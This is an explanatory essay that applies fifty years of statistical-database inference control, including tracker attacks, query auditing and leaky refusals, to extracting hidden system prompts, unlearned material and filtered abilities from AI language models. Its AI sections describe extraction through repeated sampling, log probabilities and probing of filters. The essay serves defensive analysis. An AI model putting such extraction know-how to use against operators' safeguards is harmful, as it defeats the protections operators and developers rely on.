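# What statistical database inference control teaches about limiting extraction from AI systems

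## What statistical databases and language models each try to keep hidden

A statistical database is a collection of confidential records that users can query only for aggregates, such as counts, sums and averages. In a census, for example, the agency publishes how many people live in a district and what they earn on average, but keeps each household's form confidential. An ordinary database can also serve as a statistical one for some of its users. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) gives the example of a hospital where physicians read whole patient files, while researchers may retrieve only statistics about groups of patients. Inference control is any method that stops users from deducing confidential facts from the answers they are allowed to see. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on it for more than fifty years.

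Companies that serve AI language models now have a similar problem. Over many replies, a user may work out something the company meant to withhold, such as a chatbot's instructions or material the developer tried to remove from the model. This is usually called extraction, which means recovering hidden content from an AI system, or copying its abilities, through its ordinary interface.

### One salary from two totals

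*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, a 1983 survey by Denning and Schlorer, gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An electrical engineering department has one female professor, and someone publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. The table below shows such totals, with invented figures.

| Record | Department | Sex | Salary ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
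| 1 | Electrical engineering | M | 98,000 |
| 2 | Electrical engineering | M | 105,000 |
| 3 | Electrical engineering | F | 112,000 |
| 4 | Electrical engineering | M | 91,000 |
| 5 | Electrical engineering | M | 120,000 |
| 6 | History | F | 84,000 |
| 7 | History | F | 79,000 |
| 8 | History | M | 88,000 |

Suppose the university's system rejects any question about a single person but gives totals for groups. A user asks for the total in electrical engineering and gets 526,000. The query set, meaning the group of records that a query covers, has five members. The user then asks for the men's total, which covers four records, and gets 414,000. Writing x₁ to x₅ for the five salaries, the user now holds two equations:

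x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 526,000

x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = 414,000

Subtracting the second from the first gives x₃ = 112,000. The user has to know that the department has only one woman, but could learn this by visiting the department or from two permitted counts (five professors, four men).

Using larger groups does not prevent disclosure. Wu (2021), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, imagines an employer who asks how many staff with a stigmatizing illness joined the company before a certain date, then asks the same about the following day. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person started on that date, the employer has learned from two seemingly harmless numbers that this person has the illness. Updates to a database can reveal information in the same way. When a department publishes its payroll total before and after hiring one person, the difference is the new employee's salary. Adam and Wortmann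 warn that frequent releases of a changing database expose differences that are hard to foresee.

The person Adam and Wortmann call a snooper is an authorized user asking questions that the system permits. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (2011) that encrypting the records would not help, because the leak "arises from correct operation of the database." The danger also extends beyond interactive systems. Adam and Wortmann quote a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois, split into more than two dozen categories and then by specialty and area of residence. The cells were so small that a reader could identify individual doctors.

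The subtraction produces an exact disclosure because the user learns the salary itself. A partial disclosure reduces the user's uncertainty without removing it. If the university rounds every total to the nearest 10,000, the two answers become 530,000 and 410,000, and the difference is 120,000. Each rounding can be off by at most 5,000, so the salary lies between 110,000 and 130,000. The user still learns that the professor earns more than the average man in the department. A partial disclosure can also rule out a range of values. If a count of history professors earning over 100,000 comes back as zero, the user learns that none of the three earns more than that.

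Adam and Wortmann distinguish precisely between exact and partial disclosure. For a number such as income, they count a disclosure as partial when the user obtains an estimate whose variance falls below a threshold that the database administrator sets. For a yes-or-no attribute such as a diagnosis, they class learning "yes" as exact and learning "no" as partial. A "no" is just as certain, but presumably the "yes" does the harm.

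Defenses come in three families. Query restriction refuses some queries and answers the rest exactly. Query auditing decides whether to answer a query by checking what the answer would reveal when combined with earlier ones. Perturbation adds error, either to the stored data or, in output perturbation, only to the answers. Adam and Wortmann classify auditing as a form of restriction because an auditor can also only answer or refuse, but auditing is distinct in needing a record of earlier queries and answers. Early results were discouraging. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, studied trackers, which are sets of permitted queries whose answers can be combined to answer a forbidden one. A decade later, Adam and Wortmann still knew of no single method that prevented both exact and partial disclosure.

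### A language model behind an interface

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Most users send their text to a company's servers and get a reply back, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the servers.

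The user's message is only part of the text that the model continues. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, usually puts instructions in front of it and keeps them hidden. These instructions are the system prompt. The AI developer Anthropic describes it as a way to give its model Claude context and instructions, for instance a goal or a role. A furniture shop might use one to tell the model to recommend the shop's own brand first and never to offer a discount above 15 percent. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, speaks of instructions that the model should follow regardless of what users send. If s stands for the system prompt, u for the user's text, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, then at each step the model computes

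p(yₜ | s, u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given everything before it. The system prompt s is in that condition for every token of every reply.

Choosing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the choice is. The model first gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ. With temperature T, the probability of that token is

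pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a temperature of 1, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, making the top candidate much more likely to be chosen. Raising it to 2 brings them closer together, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Near zero, the reply should in principle be the same every time, though Anthropic cautions that its results are not fully deterministic even at 0.

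The probabilities carry more information than the reply, which is a single draw and cannot show whether a token had a probability of 0.67 or 0.95. For models that support it, OpenAI's interface can return the log probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. For other models, a user can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The interface can also generate up to 128 replies to one request, which is enough to estimate a first-token probability of 0.67 with a standard error of about four percentage points.

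The companies have withdrawn some of these controls on newer models. According to Anthropic's software documentation, reproduced in RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Beta::MessageCreateParams*, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores the temperature setting. Users of OpenAI's forum have posted error messages that show similar limits. According to one, in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the only temperature allowed is 1. According to another, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log probabilities, although a user in that discussion still got some from GPT-5.1. The restrictions therefore vary between models, and users can still sample the same model repeatedly.

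A system prompt is text that an operator supplies when the model runs. Other information that a company may want to keep from users is in the model's weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains, or no longer produces, chosen data or knowledge, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel, or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. A model that has only stopped producing a passage may still contain it, and a user who finds the right approach may be able to extract it.

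Safety behavior consists of a model's trained refusals and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Here the company leaves the ability in place and tries to prevent its use. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs with separate classifiers (programs that sort requests) for biology and cybersecurity. When the system declines a request, the response names the policy area. The system may also decline requests that push the model to write out its internal reasoning, so the company guards that reasoning against extraction too.

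### Four questions for any method of protection

The same four questions apply to a rule for a salary database and a filter on a chatbot: what is secret, what must stay useful, who can pool answers, and how many queries are allowed.

Even for salaries, it takes some work to define what is secret. Denning and Schlorer treat a statistic as sensitive if its query set has one member, and add that a group of two can be sensitive as well. In the table above, the two women in history earn 163,000 between them, so either can find the other's salary by subtracting her own. Denning and Schlorer also describe a Census Bureau rule for economic data, under which a total is sensitive if n or fewer respondents account for more than k percent of it. The values of n and k are usually kept secret too. With a system prompt, the operator has to decide whether the secret is the wording or the substance, since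 a competitor who learns that the furniture shop stops at 15 percent has little need for the exact wording.

A database that refuses every query is perfectly secure, so the comparison has to include usefulness. Adam and Wortmann's ideal method gives users all the relevant nonconfidential information and protects everything confidential. For published tables, they measure how much useful information is lost by the percentage of cells the method suppresses. A chatbot has no cells to count, but it can also withhold too much. The shop's assistant must still sell furniture, and a biology filter that turns away students with homework questions fails at part of its job.

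Collusion is the pooling of answers by several users, or by one user with several accounts. If the university allowed each person a single salary query, two friends could ask for one total each and then do the subtraction together. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) considers only one analyst, on the grounds that a group of colluding analysts is equivalent to a single analyst who has all their answers. This assumption is cautious, but it is restrictive if a million honest users with no connection to each other must share one query allowance. Companies that serve models mostly work with individual accounts instead. OpenAI provides a field in which operators can send a stable identifier for each user, to help it detect people who may be breaking its rules, but a person with five accounts can have five identifiers.

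The number of queries matters because most leaks are cumulative. Adam and Wortmann use it as a measure of security, so a database is safer if a partial disclosure takes more queries. Finding the professor's salary took two. For a model, the number needed depends on how much each request returns. One request that returns 128 replies, or a table of probabilities, can reveal as much as many requests that return one reply each. Refused requests can count too. Under Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5.5, a declined request still uses part of the user's rate limit, so probing the filters leaves less of it for other requests.

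### One record among many, and one prompt behind every answer

One weak point in the comparison between databases and models is the nature of the secret. A statistical database hides individual records and publishes what they have in common. In a parable from Dwork (2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary, a smoker, sees her insurance premiums rise. The finding helps her, since she enters a program to quit, but it also harms her, and it would have done so whether or not her data were in the study. Dwork and colleagues therefore do not call this a privacy violation, since the purpose of the analysis is to learn facts about the whole population.

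This division works because one record has little influence on a statistic about many. If one of a thousand employees gets a raise of 50,000, the average salary rises by 50. A database can hide a change of that size and still publish a useful average. Differential privacy formalizes this idea by guaranteeing that adding, removing or changing one record barely changes the probability of any output.

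A system prompt is a single secret that shapes every answer, unlike a database record, which is one of many behind each statistic. If the furniture shop raises its discount limit from 15 to 30 percent, the replies to customers who haggle should change. A guarantee that replies barely depend on the prompt would therefore mean that the prompt has almost no effect. But many different wordings would produce nearly the same behavior, so an operator might still hope to hide the wording, even if the behavior can't be hidden.

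Unlearned material lies somewhere in between. A single training document resembles a database record because it is one of many, and a developer may hope to remove its influence while leaving the model otherwise mostly unchanged. Knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus is less like a record, because it is spread over many documents and overlaps with biology that the model is supposed to know. Safety behavior resembles a record even less, because the company is withholding something the model can do.

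## Refusing small queries, and the tracker attack of the 1970s

In 1970 Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller, two computer scientists at Stanford, showed how to compile a dossier on one person from a data bank that returns only counts. In their example, the user already knows some harmless facts about a man called Richard Roe. He is a 39-year-old lawyer in New York City with four children, he has married twice, and he took degrees at Harvard in 1948 and MIT in 1950. The user asks how many people in the data bank fit this description. If the answer is one, the user asks again with an extra condition, such as a felony conviction. The new count is one if Roe has a conviction and zero if he doesn't. The user can add to the dossier by repeating this step with other conditions.

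The description does not have to match only one person. In another of their examples, 57 people share John Doe's known traits. When the user adds the condition "earns more than $50,000 a year", the count is still 57, so all of them, including Doe, earn more than that.

### The size rule

The obvious defense is to refuse queries about small groups. Let n be the number of records in the database, C the condition that a query sets, and |C| the number of records that meet it. The administrator chooses a number k, and the system answers only if

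k ≤ |C| ≤ n − k.

With k = 10, the system refuses both questions about Roe, because their query set has only one record. The rule does not protect Doe, whose query set has 57 records and so exceeds the minimum.

The upper limit stops a user who cannot ask about one person from asking about everyone else instead. Denning and colleagues illustrate this with an invented college of 12 employees, where Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. All 12 salaries add up to $194,000. The salaries of the 11 employees who are not female professors of computer science add up to $179,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. Any answer about C follows from the overall total and the answer about everyone outside C, so a ban on sets smaller than k is useless without a ban on sets larger than n − k. The rule also needs k to be at most n/2, since otherwise the system would answer nothing.

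### Padding a forbidden query

Schlörer (1975), in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, described a technique that retrieves complete records despite such limits. It requires only that users can combine conditions with "and" plus either "not" or "or".

The user splits the description of the target into two parts, A and B, so that "A and B" fits only the target. The individual tracker is the condition T = "A and not B". It covers everyone in A except the target, so

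sum(A and B) = sum(A) − sum(T).

The system answers both queries on the right as long as A and T have permitted sizes. The subtraction that exposed the electrical engineer's salary was an attack of this kind, with "electrical engineering" as A and "female" as B.

Schlörer worked with counts, which are enough to bring back the question about Roe's conviction. Writing a for the characteristic in doubt,

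count(A and B and a) = count(T or (A and a)) − count(T).

Everyone in A who has the characteristic is either in T or is the target. The first count on the right is therefore one more than the second if the target has the characteristic, and equal to it if not. The query set for the first count contains T and lies inside A, so its size is permitted too. If A and T are too small, the user can pad both with the same irrelevant records, which cancel in the subtraction.

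The attack requires enough prior knowledge to single out the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science has two candidates, and learning that one of them earns $15,000 does not show whether that one is Dodd. But the knowledge needed can be modest. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Ten characteristics have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets that could serve as A, so Denning and colleagues estimate that a user who knows ten could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries. The user would then have to find a new tracker for the next person.

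### One tracker for the whole database

Denning and colleagues removed that last inconvenience. Their general tracker is any condition T that covers between 2k and n − 2k records. It need have nothing to do with the target, and the same T serves for every target. If C is a condition that covers fewer than k records, then

sum(C) = sum(C or T) + sum(C or not T) − sum(all).

The right-hand side reduces to the total for the records that meet C. A record that meets C belongs to both of the first two query sets, so the formula adds its value twice and subtracts it once, which leaves it counted once. A record that does not meet C is either in T or outside it, so it belongs to exactly one of the first two sets. The formula adds its value once and subtracts it once, which leaves nothing.

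The system will also answer the queries "C or T" and "C or not T". "C or T" covers at least 2k records, because T alone has that many. It covers fewer than k + (n − 2k) = n − k, because C has fewer than k records and T has at most n − 2k. The same holds for "C or not T", since the number of records outside T is also between 2k and n − 2k. The size rule forbids a query about all n records, but the user can get that total by adding sum(T) and sum(not T).

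Suppose a hospital has 100 employees and k = 10, so the system answers only queries that match 10 to 90 people. A general tracker must match between 20 and 80. The hospital employs 45 men, so "male" works as a tracker. The target is the hospital's only pharmacist, a woman. The salaries below are invented.

| Query | Records | Total salary ($) |
|---|---|---|
| T: men | 45 | 2,700,000 |
| not T: women | 55 | 3,400,000 |
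| C or T: pharmacists and men | 46 | 2,772,000 |
| C or not T: pharmacists and women | 55 | 3,400,000 |

The first two rows give 100 employees and a total of 6,100,000. The formula gives a count of 46 + 55 − 100 = 1, which confirms that there is only one pharmacist. Her salary is 2,772,000 + 3,400,000 − 6,100,000 = 72,000.

The fourth query only repeated the second, because the pharmacist was already among the women. One query is always repeated like this when the target is a single person, because that person is either in T or outside it. After the first two totals, each employee therefore takes only one new query. Someone with a description that singles out each employee could learn all 100 salaries from 102 different totals, each covering at least 45 people.

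A similar formula handles conditions that cover too many records. If C covers more than n − k, then

sum(C) = 2 sum(all) − sum(not C or T) − sum(not C or not T).

Denning and colleagues calculate that a user needs at most four queries to obtain any forbidden statistic, beyond the two that establish the overall total. A user who does not know whether C is too small or too large may have to try both formulas.

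### Why a stricter limit does not help

An administrator might respond by raising k. A general tracker can exist only if k is at most n/4, because otherwise no number lies between 2k and n − 2k. To rule one out, the hospital would have to set k to at least 26 and refuse every query about fewer people than that. Denning and colleagues show that even this is not enough, because a double tracker can work for k up to n/3. A double tracker is a pair of conditions, T and U, in which everyone who meets T also meets U. T must cover between k and n − 2k records, and U between 2k and n − k. With such a pair, a user can compute any forbidden statistic in at most seven queries. If k were 30, the hospital's system would answer only questions about 30 to 70 people, but a user who found a suitable pair could still work out the pharmacist's salary.

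They did not look for a general method for k above n/3, but individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2. A database can also be unsafe without a general tracker. In the college of 12 with k = 3, a general tracker must cover exactly six people. The statistics department has only three, but replacing T with "statistics" in the formula gives 75,000 + 134,000 − 194,000 = 15,000, which is again Dodd's salary. This substitution works for this target but fails for some others.

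Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that queries can pick out. They choose 4k records, with at least one from every class, and use a lemma that if 2k + 1 or more positive integers add up to 4k, some of them add up to exactly 2k. Applied to the number of chosen records in each class, the lemma shows that some of the classes, joined by "or", cover exactly 2k of the chosen records. These classes may also cover some or all of the n − 4k records that were left out, so the joined condition matches at least 2k and at most n − 2k records, which makes it a general tracker.

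For the hospital, 21 classes are enough to guarantee a general tracker, and 21 different ages among the staff would supply them. With fewer classes, there may be no general tracker. For example, if k = 2 and eight records fall into classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, a tracker would have to cover four records, but every condition covers either at most three or at least five. Data this uniform are of little interest to researchers. Denning and colleagues call it ironic that the diversity that makes a database useful also makes it likely to have a tracker.

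Finding a tracker also seems easy. Denning and colleagues cite a result of Schlörer's that if the values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99 percent of possible query sets are trackers. A user could guess a condition and use one count to check how many records match it. Real categories are not evenly filled, and Denning and colleagues admit that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. Still, any user of the hospital's system would probably try "male" within the first few attempts.

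Limiting the kinds of question users can ask does not make the rule safe either. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, studied business analysis systems that total figures only over continuous ranges, such as ages 30 to 40 and months January to March. Users cannot freely join conditions with "or" and "not", so the formulas above are not available. With two scales, such as age and month, a user can instead ask for the total of a large rectangle with the target in one corner, subtract two overlapping strips that together cover everything except the target, and add back the block where the strips overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that such a tracker exists whenever the minimum query set is no more than a ninth of the records. Finding a suitable block takes at most eight counts, and the attack then takes four totals. With d scales, the guarantee holds only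 up to 1/3ᵈ of the records, but the number of totals grows only to d + 2.

All four queries in the hospital table satisfy the size rule, and none of their answers would be harmful by itself. The rule fails because the system applies it to each query separately, while the user combines the answers. Changing k changes which combinations work, but the system still can't detect that a user is combining answers.

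### Limiting the overlap between queries

A tracker attack relies on query sets that are almost identical. In the hospital example, the set of men and the set of men plus the pharmacist share 45 records. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) therefore examined a rule that compares queries with each other. Their opening example shows that modest overlaps can also be dangerous. In it, nine political donors are sorted by industry, party, region and how much the administration favors them. The system gives only 12 totals, each for three donors who share an attribute, but together these reveal how much each donor gave.

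In their model, users may ask for the sum of any k records, and no two queries may have more than r records in common. If the user already knows l of the values, learning another one takes at least

1 + (k − l − 1)/r

queries. The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose that some combination of answers isolates the target's value. Every other unknown value in the first query has to cancel, so it must appear in at least one later query. The first query contains at least k − l − 1 such values, and each later query can include at most r of them. The user therefore needs at least (k − l − 1)/r further queries.

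For a user who starts with no known values and asks for sums of ten records, the bound is ten queries if r = 1, four if r = 3, and two if r = 9, which is the case of plain subtraction.

Dobkin and colleagues also give an attack for r = 1 that comes within a factor of two of the bound. In the smallest useful case, k = 3, there are six other records a to f and a target x. The user asks for two rows,

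a + b + c and d + e + f,

and three columns, each with the target attached,

a + d + x, b + e + x and c + f + x.

No two of these sums share more than one record. The column sums include each of the six records once and the target three times, so subtracting the row sums leaves 3x. For k = 10, the same layout has nine rows of ten records and ten columns, each containing nine records plus the target. This takes 19 queries and uses 91 records. The hospital has at least that many.

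The rule does give firm protection in some conditions. With k = 10, r = 1 and no known values, Dobkin and colleagues' results imply that such sums cannot compromise a database of fewer than 55 records. In a larger database, an administrator could stop each user after nine queries. Dobkin and colleagues take this as evidence that limits on overlap and on the number of queries can work together.

Limiting overlap makes the system refuse a great deal of ordinary research. Adam and Wortmann point out that it cannot release statistics for both a set and its subset, such as all patients and all patients undergoing a certain treatment, unless the subset is small enough to fit within the permitted overlap. Comparing a group with part of itself is one of the most common things researchers do. A strict limit also restricts how many queries the system can ever answer. If r = 1, any two hospital employees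 can appear together in only one query. The 100 employees form 4,950 pairs, and each query about ten people uses up 45 of them, so the system could answer at most 110 different queries before refusing all others. A looser limit would allow more research, but Adam and Wortmann think that, for typical values, the number of queries needed would not hinder an attacker in practice.

Enforcing the rule can also take a lot of computation, since the system may have to compare each new query set with every earlier one. Denning wrote in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) that she knew of no efficient way to do this. And if the system keeps a separate history for each user, two users can get around the rule by each asking for one of the overlapping totals and sharing the results.

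Even with one shared history, the overlap rule checks queries only in pairs, and every pair among the 19 queries in the grid attack passes. To catch that attack, the system would have to work out what a new answer reveals when combined with all the earlier ones, which is the task of query auditing. Denning thought these attacks all depended on the user's power to decide exactly which records a query covers. She preferred to remove that power, and proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the query set.

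## Auditing the history of queries, and how refusals leak, 1976 to 2014

In 1976, a year after publishing his tracker attack, Schlörer proposed threat monitoring, in which the system logs each user's queries and checks the log for signs of an attack. Adam and Wortmann trace query auditing to this proposal and to work by Hoffman a year later. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recount in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982) that people at first had to inspect the logs by hand. Someone reading a list of totals could easily miss a combination like the 19 queries of the grid attack. Chin and Ozsoyoglu therefore designed Audit Expert, a program that finds every such combination, but only for sum queries.

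### Sums as rows of a matrix

Each answered sum gives the user a linear equation in the hidden values. In a database of L records, the program represents the query as a row of L numbers, with a 1 for each record in the query set and a 0 for every other. It keeps the rows and ignores the answers. By adding, subtracting and scaling rows, it can find everything a user could compute from the answers. If a combination of rows has only one nonzero entry, the user can work out that record's value.

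Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, use a table of four students.

| Student | City | Department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York | Computer science | 82 |
| 2 | Washington | Mechanical engineering | 75 |
| 3 | Washington | Computer science | 71 |
| 4 | New York | Computer science | 83 |

The total for New York is 165 and its row is (1, 0, 0, 1). The total for computer science is 236 and its row is (1, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the first row from the second leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), so a user with both totals can subtract them to find that student 3 scored 71. If the system has already answered the query about New York, Audit Expert refuses the one about computer science.

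A matrix is more useful when the attack takes more than two queries. In an example from Adam and Wortmann, a user already has the sums

x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and x₁ + x₃ + x₅,

and asks for x₂ + x₄ + x₅. No two of these queries share more than one record, so even a strict overlap rule would allow them. The program can't try every combination of rows, because there are infinitely many. It can, however, rewrite the first three rows with the usual method for solving simultaneous equations:

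| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row now begins with a 1 in a column where the other rows have 0 (the first column for row A, the second for row B and the third for row C). Any combination that uses two or more rows therefore has at least two nonzero entries, so the program only needs to check whether any single row has exactly one. None does yet. The new query has the row (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), and subtracting row B leaves (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). An answer would reveal twice the value of x₅, so the program refuses.

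### The cost of checking

The matrix never needs more than L rows, however many queries users ask, because any further row would be a combination of existing ones. To check a query, the program subtracts up to L rows of L entries each, which takes time proportional to L², or about 10,000 steps for a hospital with 100 employees and a trillion for a database of a million people. Adam and Wortmann therefore consider the method suitable only for small databases. In 1984, Chin and colleagues reduced the time to an amount proportional to L for totals over a continuous range, such as ages 30 to 40, as long as users ask fewer than L queries. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, Audit Expert can also handle large databases in a static mode, which needs much less time and storage than checking queries as they arrive.

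The order of the queries also affects what the system releases. With the four students, it can release the total for New York or the total for computer science, but not both, so it releases whichever a user requests first. An administrator who had the whole list of queries in advance could choose refusals that keep as much information as possible available. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that this choice is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

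Updates also complicate auditing. Suppose a system has answered x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and then employee 1 leaves. If the program deletes the first column, its matrix contains the row for x₂ + x₃, as if it had already answered that query. It will then answer x₂ + x₃ on request, and the user can subtract to find the salary of the person who left. Deleting a column can also make the program detect a disclosure that hasn't happened. If it has answered x₁ + x₂ and employee 1 leaves, the row contains only x₂, although nobody has learned that salary. The program must therefore keep columns for people who have left, and the matrix can grow without limit. Shieh and Lin treat two records as linked if they share a row or are connected through a chain of such rows. Their algorithm deletes a linked group only when everyone in it has left.

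Adam and Wortmann also mention a 1983 proposal by McLeish to look for suspicious patterns instead of checking every inference. It applies to records labeled with strings of zeros and ones, where a query fixes some of the digits and leaves the rest open. McLeish calculated the share of open digits that gives an attacker the best chance, which is about 84 percent for 17-digit labels. The system would suspect users whose queries leave close to that share open. But an honest researcher might ask such queries, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could avoid them.

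Audit Expert protects only against exact disclosure to someone with no outside knowledge. Suppose the hospital releases the total salary of employees 1 and 2, then of 2 and 3, and so on up to 99 and 100. If every odd-numbered employee earned a dollar more and every even-numbered one a dollar less, all 99 totals would be the same, so no one can work out an exact salary from the totals alone, and Audit Expert allows them all. But employee 1 can subtract her own salary from the first total to get her neighbor's, use that to get the next one, and so on until she knows all 100. The administrator can prevent this by adding extra rows for facts that users already know, but has to find out what those facts are. In Audit Expert's favor, Adam and Wortmann note that an attacker must know exactly which records each query covers, and they think few users do.

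### Diagnoses and maximums

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's test assumes that a hidden value could be any number, which is not true of a diagnosis. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three sums. Let w, x, y and z stand for four patients, with 1 for those who have an illness and 0 for those who don't, and suppose a user learns that

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1.

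If fractions were possible, there would be many solutions, such as x = y = 0.3, z = 0.7 and w = 0.4, so Audit Expert would allow all three queries. But each value must be 0 or 1, which leaves only one solution. The second and third equations imply that x and y are equal, and they can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, z and w are 1, and the user has learned all four diagnoses.

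Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that deciding whether a set of sums determines any patient's diagnosis is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to catch every such case. The problem is as hard as the NP-complete problem of choosing refusals. Trying every combination of diagnoses for 100 patients would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, checks. They found an efficient method for queries that cover a continuous range on one scale, such as age, but proved that the problem becomes hard again with two scales.

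They also proposed a shortcut, which Shmatikov summarizes. The auditor allows a set of queries if it can match every patient with another who has the opposite diagnosis and appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two diagnoses would not change any answer, so the answers cannot reveal either one. The shortcut never allows an unsafe query, but it may refuse some safe ones.

They also considered queries for the maximum of a group, for which an exact test is easy. Suppose the highest value among employees 1 and 2 is 9, and the highest among employees 1 and 3 is 4. Employee 1 can have at most 4, so the 9 must belong to employee 2. In general, a user learns a value when only one member of a group could have the group's maximum, given all the answers.

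The methods for diagnoses and maximums use the actual data, whereas Audit Expert looks only at which records each query covers. Shmatikov explains why auditing diagnoses seems to require the data. The sum of two patients' diagnoses reveals both if it is 0 or 2, but neither if it is 1. An auditor that ignored the data would always have to refuse the query.

### What a refusal reveals

An offline auditor checks a finished list of queries and answers to find out whether anyone could already have learned something confidential. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) showed in *Simulatable auditing* that an obvious design for an online auditor is unsafe. In that design, the auditor computes the true answer, adds it to the list, runs the offline test, and refuses if the test finds a disclosure.

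In their example, a user asks for the sum of three values and gets 15, then asks for the maximum and gets a refusal. The auditor could safely give any maximum above 5. If it were 7, for example, the values might be 7, 7 and 1, or 7, 5 and 3, in any order. The maximum can't be below 5, because the values add up to 15. If it is exactly 5, all three values must be 5, and this is the only case in which the auditor refuses. The refusal therefore reveals all three values to the user, just as an answer would have.

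A refusal can also make a later answer unsafe. In another of Nissim's examples, which Shmatikov reproduces, the values are between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow one down to a range of about one unit. It refuses to give d₁ + d₂. The refusal reveals that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, since any other sum would leave wider ranges. The user then asks for d₂ + d₃, and the auditor answers 50. That answer would be harmless by itself, but it rules out a d₂ of 99 or more, so d₁ and d₂ are between 0 and 1, and d₃ is between 49 and 50. The auditor missed this because it checked the second query only against earlier answers, of which there were none, and didn't account for its own refusal.

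Kenthapadi writes in the doctoral thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that attackers could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. For example, an attacker can ask for the highest salary among four people and then among the first three of them. If the fourth person earns the most, the second answer would be lower and would reveal this, so the auditor refuses. But the refusal also reveals it, and the attacker already knows the amount from the first answer. If the auditor answers, the attacker asks about the first two people, and a refusal now means the third person earns the most. If no two salaries are equal, this finds the top earner in half of all groups of four, which is one person in eight overall. In the hospital with 100 employees, at most 75 queries would reveal about 12 salaries.

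### Refusals that a user could predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is simulatable auditing, in which the user could predict every refusal from past queries and answers, so that refusals reveal nothing new. Formally, there must be a simulator, meaning a program that sees the earlier queries, their answers and the new query, but not the data, and still reaches the same decision as the auditor. If D is the decision on query number t, it must have the form

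D(q₁, …, qₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where the q's are queries and the a's are the answers so far. The true answer aₜ is not part of this formula.

Such an auditor checks every answer that is consistent with the history and refuses if any of them would disclose a value. After releasing the sum of 15, it always refuses the query for the maximum, even when the true values are 1, 5 and 9, because 5 is a possible answer. The attack on groups of four fails for the same reason. Once the auditor has released the highest salary of the four, it refuses every query about three of them, whoever earns the most.

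Audit Expert already meets this condition. It doesn't use the answers, so anyone could run it on the same list of queries, and its refusals reveal nothing about the salaries. Auditing maximums takes more work because a new query has infinitely many possible answers, but only the answer's position relative to the earlier answers matters. If the system has released the maximums 4 and 9, the auditor tests those two numbers, one number between them, one below 4 and one above 9. With t earlier answers there are at most 2t + 1 cases, so an auditor for maximums can be both simulatable and efficient.

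The method withholds some harmless answers, because the auditor refuses whenever an answer might be harmful. AI services face the same choice between useful feedback and secrecy when they tell users that a request was blocked, or when a defense for system prompts generates a new reply instead of refusing. Kenthapadi and colleagues titled the 2013 journal version of their database paper *Denials leak information*.

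### From exact disclosure to changes in probability

Simulatable auditing also exposed a weakness in the usual definition of compromise, which counted only exact disclosure. That definition is too weak for salaries, because a user could learn that someone earns between $71,999 and $72,001 without it counting as a compromise. When the data have fixed limits, the definition is also too strict for a simulatable auditor. If a user asks how many of 100 patients have an illness, the answer might be 0 or 100, and either would reveal every diagnosis. The auditor would therefore have to refuse this query and every other count of diagnoses, even though the true answer is probably somewhere between the two.

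Kenthapadi and colleagues replaced this definition with a probabilistic one. They assume that the values come from a known probability distribution and divide the range of possible values into intervals. For each person and each interval, they compare the probability that the person's value lies there before and after the answers. With a tolerance of λ, they require

1 − λ ≤ (probability after) / (probability before) ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

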